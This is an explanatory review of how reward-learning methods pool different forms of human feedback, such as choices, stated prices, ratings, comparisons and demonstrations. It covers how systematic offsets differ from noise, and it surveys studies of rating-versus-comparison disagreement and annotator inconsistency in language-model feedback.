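Suppose an assistant needs to know what a gamble is worth to someone. The person's choices between the gamble and various sums of money give an estimate of $12, with a standard error (the typical size of its error) of $6. The person also says the gamble is worth $18, and such answers have a standard error of $3. Someone else then offers the person a sure $15 in place of the gamble, and the assistant must accept or refuse for them.

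If noise is the only problem, the assistant should weight each figure by the inverse of its squared standard error:

estimate = (12/36 + 18/9) / (1/36 + 1/9) = $16.80

standard error = 1 / √(1/36 + 1/9) = $2.68

The stated value gets four times the weight of the choices. The assistant refuses the $15 and is about 75% sure this is right. Most current methods for pooling feedback use this principle but model the noise in more elaborate ways.

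### Every signal as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a formula that covers many kinds of feedback. It treats each signal as a choice from a set of options, which the learner may have to guess. A "grounding" translates each option into what it would lead to, so that the option has a reward. Then

probability of choosing c = e^(β·r(c)) / (sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over all options c′)

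Here r(c) is the average reward of what option c leads to, and β is the rationality coefficient. If β is zero, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, this is the logit choice model.

A person's options are obvious when they compare two things, but less so when they switch off a robot. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off the robot as a choice between it stopping where it is and carrying on with its plan, and a demonstration as a choice among all the courses of action the person could have shown.

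The same formula can handle a stated price. Under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, suppose offers are equally likely anywhere from zero to M. Someone who states a price of x for a gamble worth v to them then gets an average payoff of

[M² + v² − (x − v)²] / 2M

Only the last term in the brackets depends on x. Putting this payoff into the formula gives a normal curve centred on v, with variance M/β, cut off at zero and M. If M is $40, a standard deviation of $3 corresponds to a β of about 4.4.

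Changing β widens or narrows the curve but leaves its peak at v. (If the curve is wide, the cut-offs can pull the average answer towards the middle of the range.) Similarly, a person choosing between the gamble and a sure sum equal to v is equally likely to pick either, whatever β is. An offset moves the peak or the sum at which both options are equally likely, so no rationality coefficient can represent it. No pair of positive coefficients can describe someone who usually chooses the P-bet but usually prices the $-bet higher.

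To combine several signals, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each. This assumes that the signals are independent given the reward function. Jeon and colleagues add that the learner can ask whichever type of question it expects to be most informative. In their experiments, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons later.

This way of picking questions can go wrong if there is an offset. In the example, a second stated value would cut the standard error to $2.00, while a second batch of choices would cut it only to $2.45. The assistant would therefore ask for another stated value, even if stated values are the distorted ones.

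The formula can accommodate a distortion the designer already understands. For example, people tend to reward or punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. But a wrong assumption about the options can lead the learner to infer the wrong preferences. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper cannot properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages, and a robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the learner's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward function.

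### Fitting a coefficient to each type of feedback

Earlier work often used the same β for every type of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate β for each type. They gave the person a known reward function to pursue, collected feedback, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer unknown reward functions.

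Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A high β makes the learner treat mistakes as deliberate, so it becomes confident in the wrong reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low value when the true one is uncertain.

They also tested the method on seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions in a navigation task. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β was especially helpful when the learner also chose which type of feedback to request.

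In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues tested three systematic biases: short-sightedness, attention only to the most intense moments, and optimism, which made good outcomes seem more likely than they were. Fitting β helped with the first two but not with optimism, the closest of the three to overpricing an unlikely prize. Even where fitting helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Similarly, *Human irrationality* found that wrongly treating biased people as merely noisy did far more damage than the biases themselves.

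A single β for each type also misses differences in noise between pairs of options, such as those that come from hard comparisons.

### MAVRL

A learner can train a separate reward model on each type of feedback and average the models. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tried this with six types, weighting the models either equally or more heavily when they were less uncertain. The average matched the best single type in one simulated walking task, but in another it did no better than a typical single type.

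Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead fit one reward function to all the feedback at once. Their method is Bayesian: it starts from a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with the probability of each piece of feedback. A neural network approximates the result by giving a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation. The learner needs a probability model, or likelihood, for each of four types of feedback:

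- **Comparisons** follow the logit choice model, with a β of their own.
- **Demonstrations** follow the same kind of rule at every step, so that people are more likely to take actions with higher long-run value.
- **Ratings** come from comparing a noisy impression of the reward with a series of cutpoints. The probability of rating k is F(ψ_k − R) − F(ψ_(k−1) − R), where R is the reward, ψ_k is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1, and F is the logistic curve.
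- **Stops** become more likely as the robot's recent actions fall further short of the best ones available.

The designer does not have to set separate weights for choices and stated values, because the likelihoods determine how much each answer counts. If the likelihoods are inaccurate, the weights will be too.

Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. They trained an agent on each inferred reward function and measured the agent's performance by the true one. In the table, random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward function scores 100.

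| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
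| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Fitting one reward model to all the feedback types together worked much better than averaging separate reward models, which scored 54.9 in the cliff grid and 47.3 in the trap grid. Part of the advantage over single types came from having more feedback in total. When the total amount of feedback was the same, a single type often did better in the grid worlds. In the trap grid, for example, comparisons alone scored 74.5, while all four types together scored 46.3.

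Although the agents scored highly, the reward functions inferred in the grid worlds were still 0.38 to 0.52 away from the true one, on a measure where 0 means equivalent. An agent can behave well if it knows which course of action is best, but the assistant in the example needs to know whether the gamble is worth more than $15.

### What the tests leave out

Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback in the MAVRL experiments from one true reward function, but they also tested what happens when the learner's assumptions about the feedback are wrong. They made the comparisons or demonstrations far noisier than the learner assumed, added noise that averages to zero to the impressions behind the ratings, or made the simulated person much slower to stop the robot.

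In the cliff and sparse grids, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, but only 38 to 50% when the demonstrations were. The slower stopping was a systematic change, but it applied to everything the robot did. No test shifted the ratings relative to the comparisons, so the results do not show how the method would handle two sets of answers that are each consistent but point to different values. Baur and colleagues leave real human feedback, which may have systematic biases, to future work.

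If a rater gives everything an extra point, the learner can correct for this by lowering the model's cutpoints. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) makes a similar correction by treating ratings as a linear function of the scores inferred from comparisons, with the same constants for every image. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that a shift common to all items leaves their order unchanged. A preference reversal requires a shift that differs between options, which shared cutpoints or constants cannot remove.

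Metz and colleagues also simulated their feedback, with noise that averages to zero, and call for studies with people to measure the biases of each feedback type. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines comparisons with ranked demonstrations, again using synthetic feedback.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the training loss, which measures how badly the reward function fits the feedback, falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward function agrees with every ranking in the feedback. No reward function can agree with rankings that contradict each other, so contradictions keep the loss at or above log 2 regardless of how long training continues. But ordinary noise also produces contradictions, so a high loss does not show that there is an offset.

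### What an offset does to the estimate

Now suppose the assistant allows for an unknown offset in stated values. It has no idea which way the offset goes, but expects it to have a standard deviation of $6. The variance of the stated value rises from 9 to 9 + 36 = 45, so

estimate = (12/36 + 18/45) / (1/36 + 1/45) = $14.67

standard error = 1 / √(1/36 + 1/45) = $4.47

The assistant now attributes $2.67 of the stated $18 to the offset. It leans towards the cash, but is only 53% sure. If it acts immediately, its expected loss from picking the worse option is $1.62, compared with $0.40 in the noise-only model. An answer that settled which option is better would therefore be worth about four times as much, which gives the assistant a reason to ask before acting.

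It should also now ask for another batch of choices instead of another stated value. The choices would reduce the standard error to $3.59, while another stated value would have the same offset and reduce the standard error only to $4.37.

The designer assumed the offset's standard deviation of $6, and the decision depends on it. If it were below about $5.20, the assistant would lean towards the gamble instead. An allowance of $6 is not excessive, since Loomes and Pogrebna's participants stated values for the $-bet that were on average nearly £12 higher than their choices implied.

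The table shows what happens if the assistant collects 100 times as much data of each kind and the averages stay at $12 and $18. In the second row, a designer has compared stated values with known values and found a typical error of $6.71. This error combines $3 of noise with a $6 offset, since √(9 + 36) ≈ 6.71, but the designer treats it all as noise.

| Model | Estimate and standard error now | With 100 times as much data |
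|---|---|---|
| Noise only | $16.80 ± $2.68 | $16.80 ± $0.27 |
| Noise only, with the noise level fitted to known values | $14.67 ± $4.47 | $14.67 ± $0.45 |
| Offset in stated values | $14.67 ± $4.47 | $12.06 ± $0.60 |
| Offsets in both choices and stated values | $15.69 ± $5.26 | $15.01 ± $4.26 |

Both noise-only models become very confident, even though the extra data do not remove the offset. Fitting the noise level gives a single stated value the right weight, which may partly explain why fitted coefficients help with some biased feedback. But the learner then treats the whole error as noise that will average out over many answers, although the offset will not.

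The third model moves towards $12 because it assumes that choices have no offset. With enough data, it is the same as trusting choices.

In the last model, the offsets in choices and in stated values are independent, each with a standard deviation of $6. With unlimited data, the estimate is $15 and the standard error is √(36/2) = $4.24. More data cannot reduce this error, because the data reveal only the difference between the two offsets. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that, in such problems generally, the data determine a range of possible answers and the prior determines how likely each one is. If the designer expected the offset in choices to have a standard deviation of only $3, the same unlimited data would give an estimate of $13.20 with a standard error of $2.68.

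The same problem arises when raters share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters' working conditions shift their judgments in the same direction, a reward model is likely to learn the shift as part of the reward. It cites evidence from supervised learning that more data does not reliably prevent this.

### When several types of feedback share an offset

A designer might try to settle the conflict by adding demonstrations. Suppose that, with unlimited data, the demonstrations also imply that the gamble is worth $12. If each of the three types of data had its own independent offset, the estimate would be (12 + 12 + 18)/3 = $14, with a standard error of $3.46.

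But a demonstration is a series of choices. If people put too much weight on the chance of winning when they choose between two options, they probably do the same when they show a robot what to do. If demonstrations have exactly the same offset as choices, adding them leaves the estimate at $15 with a standard error of $4.24.

The mistake grows with the number of types. If ten choice-like types all pointed to $12, treating them as independent would pull the estimate down to $12.55, with a standard error of $1.81. Reward-rational choice and MAVRL both make this mistake when several types share a distortion that the model leaves out, because they multiply probabilities and so count agreement between types as strong evidence even when the types are likely to be wrong in the same way.

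### The options open to a designer

The table applies the main options to the original data and the offer of $15.

| Option | Estimate and standard error | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust choices | $12 ± $6 | Take the cash | Keeps any distortion in choices and discards the more precise answers |
| Trust stated values | $18 ± $3 | Keep the gamble | Keeps any distortion in stated values |
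| Pool everything as noise | $16.80 ± $2.68 | Keep the gamble | Becomes falsely confident as data accumulate |
| Model an offset in stated values | $14.67 ± $4.47 | Lean towards the cash, and ask if that is cheap | Needs an assumed size for the offset, and eventually just trusts choices |
| Model offsets in both | $15.69 ± $5.26 | Lean towards the gamble, and ask if that is cheap | Needs two assumed sizes, and stays uncertain |
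| Keep every value from $12 to $18 | No single estimate | Undecided, since either option could cost up to $3 | Often gives no answer |
| Ask again in a third form | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer | Takes the person's time and brings a new offset |

**Trusting one type** is the simplest option, and it makes sense if the designer has an independent reason to trust that type. The trusted type can be ratings instead of choices. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) learn from ratings alone, partly because a comparison cannot show that both options are bad. They prove that their method never rules out the person's true reward function if raters sort all behaviour into the right classes. An offset that moved some behaviour into a higher class would break this condition. In their study with human raters, the method outperformed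 an earlier rating-based one, but this does not show that the ratings were free of offsets.

**Modelling offsets** has a long history in transport research. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) combined travellers' actual choices between train, bus and car with their rankings of the three in hypothetical situations. The model used one weight for time and one for cost across both kinds of data, but allowed each kind its own noise level and its own constants, which raise or lower the appeal of a means of transport regardless of time and cost.

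The constants differed significantly between the two kinds of data but the noise levels did not, so a model with only a separate noise level would have left out the main difference. That difference may not have been purely a distortion, however, because the hypothetical answers came only from bus and car passengers.

Morikawa and colleagues used the constants from actual choices in their forecasts because they wanted to predict what travellers would do. They therefore did not have to find out which answers reflected people's true preferences. An assistant that is supposed to do what is best for someone cannot use this reasoning to decide between that person's choices and stated values.

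Separate constants also cannot correct for changes in how people weigh one attribute against another. The actual choices implied that an hour of business travel was worth about $10, the hypothetical answers about $3, and the combined model about $4. If the hypothetical questions changed how people weighed time against money, the combined model's forecasts would have been distorted too. Asking people to price a bet could cause the same problem by changing how much weight they give to the prize and the chance of winning.

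In a newer example, from language models, *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates how far each annotator's judgments lean towards a particular attribute of a response. The annotators' labels show how these biases differ, but not whether everyone shares a bias. To set the shared part, the method uses the reference policy, the model against which it measures changes during training, so the result is only as neutral as that model.

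A designer who keeps a set of possible rewards doesn't have to say how likely each one is. If the gamble could be worth anything from $12 to $18, the assistant can safely take any offer above $18 and refuse any below $12. For offers in between, it can pick the option with the smaller worst possible loss, but that choice depends on where the designer thinks the range ends.

**Asking again in another form** is the only option that adds a new kind of evidence. Suppose a third form has $3 of noise and its own independent offset with a standard deviation of $6. In the model where stated values have an offset, one answer in this form would reduce the standard error from $4.47 to $3.72. That is slightly less useful than another batch of choices, but only because the model assumes that choices have no offset.

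If every form may have an offset, repeating the old questions eventually stops helping, and new forms become more useful. With unlimited data from k forms, each with an independent offset of that size, the standard error is 6/√k dollars. Reducing it to $1 would take 36 forms, so a few well-chosen ones can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. This also assumes that the offsets are as likely to be positive as negative. A reworded request for a price would probably not meet these conditions, because it would still ask for an amount of money. A probability equivalent is a better candidate because it tends to push answers in the opposite direction.

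## Do ratings and comparisons of AI outputs disagree in the same way?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who valued gambles or delayed payments. People who give feedback on language models usually compare two responses or rate each one on a scale such as 1 to 7, and neither task requires them to convert anything into money. Their ratings and comparisons also disagree, but the evidence that individuals reverse their preferences is much weaker than for gambles.

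### Judging options alone or side by side

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes the form of the answer, such as a choice or a price, from whether people see the options together (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). The two often change together, but in many of the experiments the paper reviews, switching between joint and separate evaluation reversed people's preferences even when the form of the answer stayed the same.

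In one experiment, students said how much they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Everyone answered in dollars, so response mode cannot explain the reversal.

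Hsee and colleagues explain it with the evaluability hypothesis: an attribute that is hard to judge alone counts for more when people see the options side by side. The students knew what a good grade average was, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10.

Another experiment tested this by making an attribute easier to judge. One CD player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All participants knew that less distortion was better, but only some learned that most CD players have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. The table shows the average amounts they were willing to pay.

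| What participants saw | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with the range | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once people could judge distortion without a second player to compare it with.

Something similar could happen with text. Suppose one response lists six side effects of a medicine in dry prose, and another lists three in a friendlier tone. A rater who sees only the second response can judge its tone but may not know that it leaves out side effects, which is obvious when the two responses are shown side by side.

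In the 2022 experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, showing people a second bet while they priced the first did not reduce reversals. This suggests that, for gambles, whether people choose or state a price matters more than whether they see the bets together. For text, seeing the outputs together may matter more.

*On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* argues that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable, partly because joint evaluation can give too much weight to differences that hardly affect people's experience. For example, chatbot users usually read only one response, so they may never notice that another would have been slightly livelier. But a response that leaves out a side effect could harm them even if they don't notice the omission.

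### Why a rating is not a price

Unlike a price, a rating of 5 out of 7 isn't an amount the person would accept in exchange for what they're rating. If they rate another response 4, we can infer that they prefer the first only if they applied the same standard to both.

A rater's standard depends on what the rater knows. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, based on an unfamiliar test. Without further information, the average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the lowest and highest possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

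Points on a rating scale don't match the units of any attribute of the text, so scale compatibility doesn't clearly predict which response ratings should favor. The fixed top of the scale also rules out anything like the very high prices people give $-bets. However, a scale with few points produces many ties, because a person who slightly prefers one response may still give both a 6.

### An early test with chatbot responses

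Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of responses from Alpaca, a small language model. They converted each pair of ratings into a comparison by treating the higher-rated response as preferred and equal ratings as a tie. Annotators could also declare a tie when comparing responses directly.

| Result of the ratings and the comparison | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
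|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One is a tie and the other is not | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons therefore disagreed 59.4% of the time for people and 58% of the time for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Most of these disagreements involved a tie, and only the bottom row resembles a preference reversal.

In the bottom row, 13 people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons, so even this row does not show people contradicting themselves. Some disagreement would be normal even if everyone had done the same task. To measure that disagreement, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement.

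Scoring the human column of the table in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so ratings and comparisons agreed about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with other people's. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the table combines three people's answers in each task. Combining answers reduces noise, which should have raised agreement if both tasks measured the same thing. The task may therefore have had some effect, but the 59.4% figure is not enough to establish one.

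GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the comparisons, so differences between annotators cannot explain the disagreements between them. Its many ties can explain most of these disagreements. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its preference after they swapped the order of the responses.

They also collected ratings of responses shown side by side. When they converted these ratings into preferences, 58% disagreed with the preferences implied by separate ratings. As in the hiring experiment, the only difference was whether annotators saw the responses together or separately. But without repeated ratings of the same kind, we can't tell how much of the 58% was noise.

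Some annotators' written explanations hint at what changes between rating and comparing, though one example can't establish a pattern. In this example, the instructions asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither response contained a blank. People who rated the responses separately focused on the broken rules, and gave one response 4, 4 and 5 and the other 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the lower-rated one, and one of them explained that it was more of a riddle and that the higher-rated response was boring. Rule-breaking is easy to judge in a response read alone, but dullness may be easier to notice beside a livelier response.

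### Training on one form and judging in another

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges decided whether each selected response was better than one from a different OpenAI model. The table shows by how many percentage points each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

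| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating them separately | 5.0 | 4.3 |

The model trained on comparisons did much better than the one trained on ratings when people compared responses, but the two were practically tied when people rated them. The human results therefore only partly support the claim that each model does better when evaluated with the kind of feedback it was trained on.

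The pattern was clearer with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The version trained on comparisons scored 3.4 points higher than the version trained on ratings when GPT-3.5 compared responses, but 5.7 points lower when GPT-3.5 rated them. A similar reversal appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the training method was not the cause.

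As with gambles, unequal noise should usually change the margin but not the winner. An offset could change the winner, because a reward model can learn what GPT-3.5 favours in one task and then do better when GPT-3.5 judges in the same task. But each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Newer evidence from AI judges and art experts

Later studies of AI judges give mixed results. *MENLO* (2025) kept the grading task the same and changed only whether the judge saw one response or two. Judges graded more accurately when they saw two, and their accuracy in identifying the better response rose by up to 18%. Seeing two responses also helped more than seeing three graded examples, so showing these judges what good and bad responses looked like did not fully replace a direct comparison.

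*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that the scores AI judges gave individual speech recordings were only weakly related to which recordings they preferred in direct comparisons. Changing the volume had no significant effect on one judge's individual scores, but in direct comparisons the louder version won and the quieter one lost. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this pattern if volume is hard to judge without a comparison.

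*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) converted separate scores into preferences and found that they matched the reference labels about as well as direct comparisons did, with no statistically significant difference. The two methods may still have given different answers, since they could have made mistakes on different pairs.

The closest human study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three sets of 50. The experts' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each task.

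This suggests that comparisons are less noisy or less affected by how people use a rating scale, but it does not show that they are more accurate. If seeing two paintings together led every expert to overvalue bold colours, that shared bias would increase their agreement.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

In the ICML paper *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic question of whether annotators have a preference to report at all. They place answers on a spectrum from those that give no information about the person's values to those that give a strong signal of them.

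| Type of answer | How it arises | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The person is confused or inattentive, or the question is faulty | Fix the question or screen annotators |
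| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | Use it for training |

They propose telling these apart by repeating questions later, rewording them, reordering the options, and asking about related cases. They acknowledge that these checks cannot detect when people consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" in different ways.

The first check was applied to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. It covered 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in a pair rated by the same person. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

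Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These labels depend heavily on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but a careless mistake could produce the same scores. If the person saw the greeting next to different alternatives each time, joint evaluation could also explain the change.

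In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of people's ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

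These inconsistencies are all between ratings, so they do not show a conflict between response modes. Someone can give erratic ratings that agree with their choices on average. Conversely, Loomes and Pogrebna's participants gave very similar values to similar $-bets, but those values had little to do with their choices.

### What filtering annotators removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Both results come from only one of the two datasets they analyse, PluriHarms, and both seem to overstate the effect of filtering.

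They simulated majority votes among five annotators, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. According to their appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure matches only the sum of the two, 28 prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

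Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline prompts. The same shift in ratings would change fewer verdicts in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so someone who gives a low score to a question about preventing self-injury and a high score to a request for dangerous instructions will look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week.

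Annotators who were less consistent by this measure also rated prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results, but it could equally mean that filtering these annotators out removes people with sincere but more lenient opinions.

Li and colleagues found that some disagreement in PluriHarms was related to annotators' traits. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation on their own. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits did not usefully predict inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent annotators may not exclude any particular demographic group. The remaining annotators would still be stricter on average.

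Repeating the same prompts could help settle this. If the lenient annotators gave the same low ratings again, their ratings would reflect stable opinions, and a developer would need some other reason to exclude them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Choice blindness and errors in labels

In choice-blindness experiments, people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, participants saw only the response they had selected and had to explain why they preferred it. In four trials per person, they saw the rejected response instead.

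Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). But 34.5% of their explanations matched the response they had originally chosen, while 21% matched the swapped one and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Many people therefore seem to have remembered something about their original choice, even though they didn't object to the swap.

Wu sees this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. But the software recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary annotation involves no swap. The experiment shows that people often accept a false report of their choice, not that they would choose differently if asked again. Wu did not repeat the comparisons and leaves that test to future work.

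Wu also studied what happens to a reward model when some of its training labels are wrong. Randomly swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model needed 32.6% swapped for the same effect. Accuracy was a poor warning sign, since the small model's fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped.

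Random errors weaken a preference but do not reverse it, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer an accurate response to a lively one. If every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the accurate response still wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. If instead only people who prefer the accurate response make mistakes, and a fifth of them pick the lively one, the accurate response wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time. The majority preference is reversed in this second case, even though only 12% of the labels are wrong, compared with 20% in the first.

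Errors can also concentrate on particular pairs. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in three ways and measured how often the small model's preferences on test pairs differed from those of a model trained on the original labels. They differed 20% of the time after random swaps, 23% after swaps on the pairs with the largest reward differences, and 40% after swaps on the closest pairs. This is an extreme test, because every label in the targeted group was wrong, but annotators are most likely to be inconsistent on close pairs.

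Wu left the labels on the test pairs unchanged. If an offset affected both the training and test labels, a reward model would score better by learning it, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

### The missing dataset

To find out whether people's ratings and comparisons of text really conflict, researchers need the same people to do both tasks with the same responses, several times each. Existing studies meet only some of these conditions. For *Command A* (2025), a language model's technical report, annotators scored two responses from 1 to 5 and then stated a preference in the same task, so they could make their preference match the scores they had just given. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) collected ratings and comparisons in separate studies and analysed them independently. Zhao and colleagues had the same experts do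 both tasks, but with paintings instead of text, and the experts judged each painting or pair only once.

A better study would have each person rate responses one at a time, rate them side by side, and choose between them, in random order and on different days. Comparing the two kinds of rating would isolate the effect of seeing the responses together. Comparing side-by-side ratings with choices would isolate the effect of choosing instead of rating. With 20 pairs and four repetitions, each person would complete 160 single ratings, 80 side-by-side ratings and 80 choices. A fine-grained rating scale would reduce ties.

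Repetition provides the baseline that Bansal and colleagues lacked. Suppose a person chooses response A with probability a and rates it higher with probability b, with no ties and independent errors. Then

contradictions between tasks − average contradictions within each task = (a − b)²

Suppose the first of two outputs is chosen 70% of the time (a = 0.7) but rated higher only 40% of the time (b = 0.4). Two choices then contradict each other 42% of the time, two pairs of ratings 48%, and a choice and a pair of ratings 54%. The last figure is 9 percentage points above the 45% average of the first two, a difference equal to (a − b)². A researcher who saw only the 54% could easily mistake ordinary inconsistency for a large effect of switching between choosing and rating.

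Unequal noise could also produce an excess, so opposite majorities in the two tasks, as in this example, would be stronger evidence of a systematic conflict. To learn which task is more accurate, the researchers could include some pairs that differ only by a planted factual error and check whether people miss the error more often when rating or when choosing.
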